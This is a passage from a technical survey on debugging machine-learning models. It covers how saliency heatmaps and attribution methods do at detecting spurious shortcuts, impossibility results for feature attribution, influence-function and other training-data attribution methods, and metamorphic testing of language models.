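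The sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three types of heatmap. Testers firmly rejected the models with mislabelled training data, reset weights or unfamiliar breeds, but nearly always because the predicted breeds were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds was the only faulty one whose predictions didn't reveal the fault. Most testers noticed that its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some testers still recommended it. The researchers note that people may rely on predictions less in subjects they know nothing about, because they can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

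### When nobody knows what to look for

In these tests the researchers knew where to look because they had put the fault there, but an engineer who receives a finished model may not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they gave the images with one label a visual marker: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the marker, they added it to images that the model had given other labels. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the matching label, they classed the model as relying on the marker. If fewer than 10% switched, they classed it as sound.

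When an image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it fairly well. Their similarity to a picture with only the tag marked ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, depending on the method and the dataset. The researchers concluded that the maps gave no useful warning on images without the tag. Yet for three of the four methods, the shortcut model's maps did differ from the sound model's on those images. Their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which the researchers' own guide describes as weak or close to it. However, an engineer has only one model, with no sound version to compare it with, and wouldn't know which differences indicate a fault.

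By contrast, the blur was hard to detect with any of the methods, even when the researchers were looking for it. Heatmaps are badly suited to showing a property that is spread across a picture. Such shortcuts occur in practice, and the paper mentions a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used for the X-ray.

The maps also raised false alarms. On tagged images of dogs, gradient maps matched the tag with a score of 0.76 for a model without the shortcut and 0.71 for the model with it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in the first model's map might spend days trying to fix a fault the model didn't have.

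One method, TCAV, did better on false alarms. It measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures, such as pictures of the tag. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It also can't detect a concept that nobody has thought to define.

The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned only one of two groups that the model might be using spurious signs. The table shows the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend". The third method ranks training examples by their influence on the prediction.

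| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any explanation rated the shortcut model 3, while people who saw only its predictions rated it 4. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it.

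The results are easier to understand if we separate confirming a suspected fault from discovering an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues recommend confirming a fault by explaining inputs that contain the suspected sign and computing the attribution for the label that goes with it. A heatmap of an untagged X-ray, or one for a different label, may not reveal the fault. We can only choose the right inputs and label if we already suspect the fault.

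Finding a bug also depends on which explanations a person happens to read. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews. A network trained on the rest learned to treat "movie" as praise, and its accuracy on test reviews with that word fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews were affected. Someone who read ten randomly chosen explanations would have at most a 29% chance of seeing one that contained the word, and would then have to find it suspicious. Many studies of explanations avoid this problem by showing people only cases that contain the bug, much as the husky study did.

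### What a classifier can find in a heatmap

People may miss signs that are present in the explanations. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded to the 2022 results by training a classifier to look for these signs. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind to tell from a single explanation whether a network used the shortcut, and was then tested on the remaining 60 networks. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means that it found nothing useful.

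The pictures were simple shapes, and the shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. With integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and at least 0.98 on three-dimensional ones. It was just as accurate on three-dimensional pictures that lacked the shortcut and had an unrelated label. The researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that a person could have used.

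Cardozo and colleagues also tested the similarity scores from the 2022 paper, using artificial heatmaps of known quality. An ideal heatmap scored 1.000 for highlighting a known shortcut, and pure noise scored 0.965. The test used small drawings, and the scores may be more informative for X-rays, but the exact values in the 2022 paper deserve some suspicion.

Their reply doesn't overturn the main conclusion. The classifier needed 140 labelled networks to learn what each shortcut does to a heatmap, and planting a shortcut in 70 networks requires already knowing what it is. The classifier may also have learned to recognise some side effect of training on altered pictures. The experiment does show that heatmaps contain more information than people can see in them. To detect unknown shortcuts, though, a classifier would have to work on kinds of shortcut that weren't in its training data, and they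 didn't test that.

### Different behaviour, same score

Experiments cover only the methods and models tested. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score is the same as it would be if that feature's contribution were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

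The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single feature $x$, an input of $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0. The four models below are linear between the points shown and continue in the same direction beyond 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Effect of raising $x$ slightly above 1 | Score of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Output rises | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | Output falls | 1 |
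| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Output rises | 0 |

With one feature, completeness means the score must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Models A, B and C therefore get the same score, although they respond to a small increase in $x$ in three different ways. Model D matches A everywhere above 0.5 but gets a different score because the two differ at the baseline. The proof extends this to many features by using models that depend on only one of them. Linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

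Now suppose someone has to decide, from the score alone, which of two behaviours a model has near the input. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising one behaviour and specificity the chance of recognising the other, each measured on the model where the decision rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every possible rule

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already reaches this limit, scoring 0.5 on both. The result requires the baseline to extend outside the region of interest and the type of model to be flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that region. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

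People do read scores in the way the theorem rules out. The paper quotes a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A score of zero doesn't justify that conclusion, as the earlier examples with Shapley values also showed.

A worst-case proof might matter little in practice if training rarely produced models like B or D. To test this, the researchers trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every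 method was close to guessing. The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because the features were single pixels, while people use heatmaps to find regions of many pixels, such as a watermark.

The theorem also doesn't apply to some methods and uses. If the model is linear, the usual methods all give the right answer. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. And anyone who can run the model can change the feature and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. For one feature, their formula implies that five random changes of up to 5% will detect an effect larger than 1% at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that may act together, the number rises to about 20,000. An investigator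 who already suspects a watermark can avoid most of these runs by treating the whole watermark as one feature and removing it.

### Correlated features have no stable ranking

The second proof concerns what happens when someone retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They define three properties:

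- **Faithful.** If a model gives feature $j$ a higher score than feature $k$, the ranking for that model puts $j$ above $k$.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete.** The ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the previous proof.)

They proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two equally good models order a pair of correlated features in opposite ways. Suppose one model relies more on $j$ and the other more on $k$. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say $j$. A stable ranking must then put $j$ first for the second model too, which contradicts faithfulness to that model because it relies more on $k$. The same argument applies if the ranking puts $k$ first. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified this result and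 the rest of the paper's formal framework.

Such pairs of models are easy to find. If features $j$ and $k$ play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside any model that favours $j$ gives an equally accurate model that favours $k$. In practice, changing the random seed is often enough. Gradient boosting, for example, builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. The first tree happens to use one of the two features and captures most of the information they share, so later trees gain little from the other.

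If two features have correlation $\rho$, the simplest version of the theory predicts that the trees will use the leading feature $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as often as the other, or about 5.3 times as often at a correlation of 0.9. The measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula considerably overstates the effect. But even a small lead changes the ranking. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the order flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

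Debugging usually doesn't require all three properties, because someone investigating a deployed model needs a ranking faithful to that model and can give up stability. The proof doesn't rule out an accurate account of one model, and it doesn't apply to features whose order never changes between training runs. It does mean that a diagnosis of one model may not carry over to the next version. If this month's credit model relies on income and next month's relies on the ratio of debt to income, a fairness audit of the first could be misleading about the second.

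Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces flips to less than 1% and ranks interchangeable features as tied. Averaging is a sensible way to describe what a training procedure tends to produce, but it's unsuitable for finding a shortcut in one model, because that model may rely entirely on a feature that gets only half the credit in the average.

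### When methods disagree

Investigators often run several attribution methods and hope that the results agree. In the test with birds and dogs, 15 methods explained the same network and scored from 0.06 to 0.70 against the same strict standard. Even a single method can give conflicting results. When Bilodeau and colleagues changed the baseline for integrated gradients from each feature's average value to its minimum, the method generally predicted the model's behaviour better, but they could not have known in advance which baseline to use.

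A convincing map can be wrong. In the 2022 tests, guided backpropagation was the best method at highlighting a known tag on all three datasets, but it was also the most likely to highlight the tag in a model that ignored it. Its maps also barely change when the model's upper layers are random. A method that highlights anything visually distinctive would produce all three results.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, whereas SHAP compares an input with a collection of others, so a feature can score high under one and very low under the other. Agreement can also be misleading, because SHAP and integrated gradients share the two properties that force both to give models A and B the same score. When two methods conflict, it is better to find an input change for which their explanations imply different outcomes, and run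 the model on it. Choosing the method with the more sensible map instead relies on the investigator's own expectations.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

An accurate explanation is only useful if it helps someone make a better decision, and experiments with people have mostly been discouraging. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but only helped them to a limited extent to predict its output on new pictures. Their 2022 paper cites another study in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

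*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews further experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, without improving the joint performance of person and machine. Jesus and colleagues found that people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone. These studies measured decisions about individual cases. A developer looking for a bug has more time and different goals, and LIME did help people repair the newsgroup classifier.

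One possible remedy is to have a language model turn the scores into plain English. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, the language models GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (early 2025) wrote explanations from the SHAP values. The same two models then acted as the readers, so the study did not test human decisions. They always saw the input features and the forecast, and in most comparisons they also saw the SHAP values.

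| Task for the reader | Accuracy without written explanation | Accuracy with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Guess how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in a separate run with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes if a feature changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Guess the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
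| Recognise altered inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, especially in the fourth row, where the uncertainty was very large. Readers who received the placebo, an explanation written for a different week, were right 45.8% of the time. Their confidence rose slightly, about as much as with the real explanation.

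The last row is the most relevant to debugging. The researchers changed the past consumption figures so that they no longer fitted the season, for example by making consumption very low in winter weeks. The language models described the resulting SHAP values as though nothing were wrong, and readers who saw these descriptions noticed the problem half as often. An explanation can be faithful to the model and still make a bad input look reasonable. The researchers suggest checking separately whether an input resembles the training data, and showing a warning before the explanation if it doesn't.

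It's unclear how far this applies to people. In most of the tasks, the readers already had the SHAP values and could interpret them, so the text could add little. Someone who can't read a table of SHAP values might learn more from a written version, but fluent text might also reassure them more easily. The researchers expect the problem to be worse with human readers, but they haven't tested that.

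## Tracing a failure to the training data

Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps barely change when a network learns a photograph under the wrong label, so anyone who suspects bad labels has to look at the training set itself. Training-data attribution scores each training example by its contribution to an output. The goal is usually to find the examples whose removal, followed by retraining, would have changed that output.

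Directly testing which training examples caused a failure means retraining the model once per example, or 50,000 times for a collection of 50,000 photographs. Testing pairs and larger groups would take far more retraining. Nearly all the research therefore tries to estimate the answer without retraining.

### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a method that statisticians had used on small linear models since the 1970s. The method calculates how far the model's best parameters would move if a training example were given slightly more or less weight, rather than removed.

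Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ training examples. Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to one example $z$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. At the new minimum the slope is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

The old slope $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ was also zero. For a small move $\Delta$, the slope of $R$ therefore becomes roughly $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It has a row and a column for every weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. Solving for the move gives

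$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The effect on the loss for a test input is the move multiplied by the slope of that loss:

$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

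A positive result means that the loss would rise without the example, so the example was helping, while a negative result means it was doing harm. The Hessian measures how strongly the other examples constrain the weights in each direction. If they hardly constrain a direction, a single example can move the weights a long way along it.

Finding the training examples that affected a prediction differs from finding similar ones. In a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found training images of 7s that made the model less confident that another 7 was a 7.

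For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, which makes it far too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it by computing $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ with an iterative method that needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once per test input, then multiply the result by each training example's gradient.

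### A case small enough to check

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ fitted to the data 0, 0, 0 and 8 with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 2. There, the loss on the last example has slope $2 - 8 = -6$ and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that dropping the 8 changes the fit by $\tfrac{1}{4}\times(-6) = -1.5$. The true change is −2, because the mean of the three zeros is 0.

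The predicted and true changes differ because the formula uses the Hessian of the full dataset. Each of the four examples contributes a quarter of the curvature, so removing the 8 leaves three quarters. Dividing 1.5 by 0.75 gives the correct change of 2. With $n$ examples, the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the predicted one, so the error is negligible for a mean of 10,000 numbers.

The method has more serious problems with large networks. The curvature changes as the weights move, so a straight-line prediction can go wrong even for a small change. A network has many minima, and retraining may end in a different one. Training usually stops before reaching any minimum, so the slope of the loss wasn't zero at the original weights. The Hessian may also have no inverse, in which case researchers use damping, which adds a small constant to its diagonal.

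### Finding bad training examples

Koh and Liang tested the method by planting a bug in hospital data. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom returned. They deleted 20 of the children who hadn't returned, which left four children, three of whom had. The model trained on the altered data made mistakes on many children in the test set.

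Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. But computing each training patient's influence on the prediction for one misclassified child showed that the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

They also looked for wrong labels in a collection of 4,147 emails after flipping 10% of the "spam" labels. They ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss, an estimate of how much worse the model would do on that email if it hadn't been trained on it. A simulated reviewer then checked the emails in that order and corrected any wrong labels. This repaired the data with fewer checks than starting from the emails with the highest loss, and far fewer than checking at random.

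Both tests used logistic regression, for which the formula's assumptions hold, and the hospital bug depended on only four patients. A shortcut is harder to trace. In the ship collection from the first section, the model can learn the watermark rule from 450 photographs, and removing one leaves 449. Each photograph could therefore have little influence, even though together they cause the whole fault. This may help explain why, in the earlier test of unknown shortcuts, people who saw influential training examples rated the shortcut model no lower than the sound one.

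### Are the estimates reliable in deep networks?

Koh and Liang also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the accuracy of these predictions depends heavily on the network.

One test on handwritten digits compared the predicted effects of removing each of the 40 most influential training images with the effects measured by retraining, using the test image with the highest loss. The correlation was 0.95 for a network of about 2,600 weights, 0.83 for one of 44,000, and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Correlations for the deeper networks were higher on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where ResNet-50 reached 0.46. Training settings also affected the results.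 In a tiny network that classifies irises, the rank correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.51 without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

On ImageNet the correlation was below 0.15, but that result is hard to interpret. When Basu and colleagues continued training with every image included, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images, so retraining was a poor standard for judging the estimates.

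Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates accurately answer a different question. They separated the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

1. **Starting point.** Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula describes a small move from the trained weights.
2. **Damping.** The constant added to the Hessian acts as a penalty on moving far from those weights.
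3. **Unfinished training.** Part of the change after retraining comes from further training on everything else, not from the missing example.
4. **Straight-line approximation.** The formula ignores changes in curvature.
5. **Approximate solving.** Software only estimates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every network they tested. They then defined a target without those three differences, called the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and raises the loss on the chosen example, while penalising changes to the weights and to the network's predictions on the training data. It describes how the existing network would change if it had to forget one example and otherwise stay much the same.

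Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the estimates' correlation with the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Their correlation with the new target ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The negative figures probably make retraining look like a worse target than it is, because the researchers deleted only 20 randomly chosen examples per network. Deleting a random example usually has almost no effect, so the formula had little to predict.

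The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that the estimates poorly match the results of retraining in many deep networks, although Bae and colleagues saw no strong effect of depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice. The new target is good enough for choosing which examples a person should inspect, and Bae and colleagues show that it can identify mislabelled ones. It is less useful for predicting whether deleting those examples and retraining will fix the bug, which is often what people need to know.

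### Alternatives and their costs

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run instead of analysing its endpoint. A training step on example $z$ moves the weights against that example's gradient. If the test input's gradient points the same way, the step also lowers the test loss. TracIn adds up this agreement over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

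$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the size of the training step. The method doesn't require inverting a Hessian, but it does require saved checkpoints and, at each one, a new gradient for every training example. The score describes what an example contributed during training, but doesn't account for other examples from which the model would have learned the same thing in its absence.

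Datamodels, from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2022, apply LIME's procedure to the training set. The researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on one test input, and fit a linear model that predicts this output based on which training examples were in the subset. Each example's coefficient is its score. The method measures the effect of retraining directly, but it needs a huge number of trained models because a set of 50,000 photographs has 50,000 coefficients to estimate.

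TRAK (Sung Min Park and colleagues, 2023) approximates the same prediction with far fewer models. It treats each trained network as linear in its weights, compresses every example's gradient to a few thousand numbers by random projection, and solves the resulting small regression. Averaging over several networks, often ten or more, makes the scores more stable.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through the whole training run. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same examples always produce the same model. The algorithm then works backwards from the final output through every training step and adds up the effect of each example's weight in the training loss. MAGIC predicts how this particular model would have turned out if its training data had been different, which is closer to what someone debugging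 a deployed model wants to know than TRAK's prediction of how a newly trained model would behave on average.

For one test image on CIFAR-10, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the network once, and TRAK and the other leading method were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC must repeat the work for every new test input, while the total running time of the other two methods stays roughly constant. MAGIC also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. Ilyas and Engstrom can often achieve this by treating the first few hundred training steps as a fixed starting point, but MAGIC then doesn't measure influences from those steps.

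An exact influence function still gives a straight-line prediction, so for the data 0, 0, 0 and 8, MAGIC would also predict a drop of 1.5.

### Scoring estimates against real retraining

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, often half of it each time, and retrain the model on each subset. For each one they also add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples it contains. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' actual outputs $F(S_m)$:

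$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho_{\text{rank}}\Big(\sum_{i \in S_m} \tau_i,\; F(S_m)\Big)_{m=1,\dots,M}$$

They average it over many test inputs. A method that orders the subsets perfectly scores 1, and random scores give about 0.

Random differences between training runs lower the correlation measured in this test, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculated by how much in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Let $\lambda$ be the variance due to these random differences divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If researchers average $R$ retrainings per subset, the ordinary correlation is divided by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the typical $\lambda$ was 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. A low published score may therefore partly reflect too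 few retrainings. By estimating the noise and correcting for it, Vary and colleagues reproduced standard five-run scores with two to five times fewer retrainings.

In a recent test on a language model, they also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million weights, on 400 random halves of a set of Wikipedia articles, 20 times each. EK-FAC, an efficient form of the influence function, scored 0.464. This is clearly better than chance, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

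MAGIC scored much higher. With a random 1% of the data removed, it reached 0.96 on CIFAR-10, against about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it reached 0.97, while the others did no better than guessing. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.464, because removing 1% is a much smaller change than removing half and the fixed training order eliminates the noise. MAGIC's scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. Still, they tested all the methods the same way, so MAGIC's advantage is real for small deletions.

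### Finding where a language model learned something

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adapted influence functions to language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, using the target that Bae and colleagues had proposed. They replace the Hessian with a damped approximation that always has an inverse. Their approximation, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately, which breaks a calculation too large to carry out into manageable parts.

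A method that scores low on random subsets may still find the source of a particular fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by teaching Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. Only their documents mentioned the function, so they knew which ones were responsible for a correct answer. They measured the share of these documents that each method ranked at the top.

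With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, mainly because the invented names appeared in both the question and the right documents. Keyword search would be less useful for tracing a behaviour such as flattery, which has no distinctive vocabulary.

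Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. First, only a few words in a document state the fact, so averaging over the whole document dilutes their effect. Second, the usual loss gives those words little weight once the model has learned them. Its gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct word, so a word predicted with 99% confidence contributes only a hundredth of what it would without that factor. The researchers used a different loss that removes the factor, and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the success rate of a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%.

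A retraining test on a separate set of facts supports changing the loss. The researchers deleted the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy on those facts fell. The drop grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK with the new loss, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. This is stronger evidence than the invented functions provide, because it shows that the model depended on the documents.

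For larger models, researchers often settle for checking whether the retrieved text looks relevant. *LoRIF* (2026) reports attributions for models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the top training example for each of 1,000 queries per model from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.04 for the smaller model and 2.91 for the larger one. These ratings can't replace retraining, because a relevant passage may have had no effect on the output and an influential one may look irrelevant.

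Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the question and ask how the model's loss on its training data would change if it had trained on its own output. They make two copies of the model and train each for ten steps, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then compare the two copies' losses on every training passage and rank the passages with the largest differences highest. This avoids computing a gradient for each passage, but every new output needs two more passes through the entire training set.

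Berdoz and colleagues tested their method on small GPT-2-style models by taking one training step on the passages it ranked highest and measuring the change in the output's probability. With 20 passages from Wikipedia, the probability changed by 77%, against 68% for keyword search and 9% for random passages. With only the top passage, keyword search did better. The method's lead was larger on literary texts, where the passages and the output were linked by style. Retraining without the method's top passages also raised the loss more than retraining without those chosen by other methods, but they ran that check on only four outputs. The ranking also ignores the direction of the change, so it doesn't show whether a passage made the output more or less likely.

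### Causes for groups of errors

Most of these methods explain one output at a time, which may not be what developers need. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning outside academia, six of them developers. None had heard of training-data attribution, although the developers already spent much of their debugging time on data.

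The researchers then gave 31 people with experience of building models a mock debugging tool. It showed them a misclassified bird and a wrong credit decision, and let them choose what to see about the training data. Nobody chose to see only one training example. In 64% of cases they chose ten, the maximum, mostly to get an overview of the error. They disagreed about what the scores should measure. Depending on what they thought had gone wrong, they wanted to see the effect of removing examples, changing their labels or giving them more weight.

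Some participants also wanted to group the mistakes. They pointed out that one wrong answer may be part of a broader problem, and that linking training data to a set of similar errors would be more useful than linking it to a single error. This came up only four times, mainly in additional comments, and the study hadn't set out to test it, so it isn't an established preference. The suggestion is sensible, though, and it fits the shortcuts described earlier, which cause many errors of the same kind.

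The effect of removing a group of training examples is difficult to estimate with existing methods. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a group can move the weights too far for a straight-line estimate to be accurate. If the data are 0, 0, 8 and 8, the influence formula predicts that dropping both 8s lowers the mean by 2, but the true drop is 4. The paper adds a correction for curvature, which improved the estimates for linear models. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds that scores for individual examples miss joint effects. If either of two documents is enough to teach a fact, the model still learns it when one is removed but not when both are, and no sum of two separate scores can represent that.

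Analysing a group of errors together is much easier. An investigator can replace the test input's gradient in the influence formula with the average gradient over a set of similar mistakes, which takes little more computation than analysing one mistake. For the ship model, the set would be the unmarked ships that it failed to recognise. Deciding which mistakes belong together is the hard part.

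## Test suites for named behaviours: CheckList and what followed

Mistakes of the same kind are easier to collect with inputs written to reveal them. In black-box testing, software engineers write inputs for each thing a program should be able to do and check only the outputs. They can reuse the same suite on the next version of the program and on a competitor's program. They can test a trained model the same way, but every input needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output is correct, and paying people to label outputs is slow and expensive.

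### Tests without labels

Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, replaces labels with relations between outputs. A tester who doesn't know whether a review is positive still knows that correcting a typo shouldn't change the answer. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big)$$

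Here $\mathcal{R}_i$ is a relation between the inputs, such as "$x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$", and $\mathcal{R}_o$ is the relation that should then hold between the model's outputs, such as "the labels are the same". The model fails the test if the first relation holds and the second doesn't.

In one of their tests, GPT-4 had to judge whether a passage implied that a man was performing. It answered "neutral" for the original wording, meaning that the passage left the question open, and "entailment" for a paraphrase, meaning that the passage did imply it. At least one answer had to be wrong, so the test exposed a fault without a label. ("Neutral" was correct, because the man could have been playing at home.)

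Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier papers, wrote software for 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The failure rate averaged 18% and ranged from almost zero to 80%, depending on the relation. The highest rate came from swapping the two names in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, where the model should return the opposite relationship. But when the researchers checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults, because language is ambiguous and an edit that should preserve the meaning sometimes doesn't. If that sample was typical, the rate of real faults was closer to 11%.

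A model can also pass by giving the same wrong answer twice. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave matching answers to 75.3% of paired questions at one level of difficulty. After correction for chance, its agreement across all levels averaged zero. Accuracy alone can mislead too. On the longest chains of "in front of" and "behind" statements, GPT-5 answered 76.0% of the original questions correctly but gave matching answers to only 67.0% of the pairs. Where labels exist, it makes sense to report both accuracy and agreement.

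### Rewordings that change the answer

LIME shows which words in an input mattered to one prediction. It doesn't reveal that the model would have answered differently if someone had phrased the same question another way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for such cases automatically. They call a rewording $x'$ of a sentence $x$ a semantically equivalent adversary if

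$$\mathrm{SEA}(x, x') = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{SemEq}(x, x') \wedge f(x) \neq f(x')\big]$$

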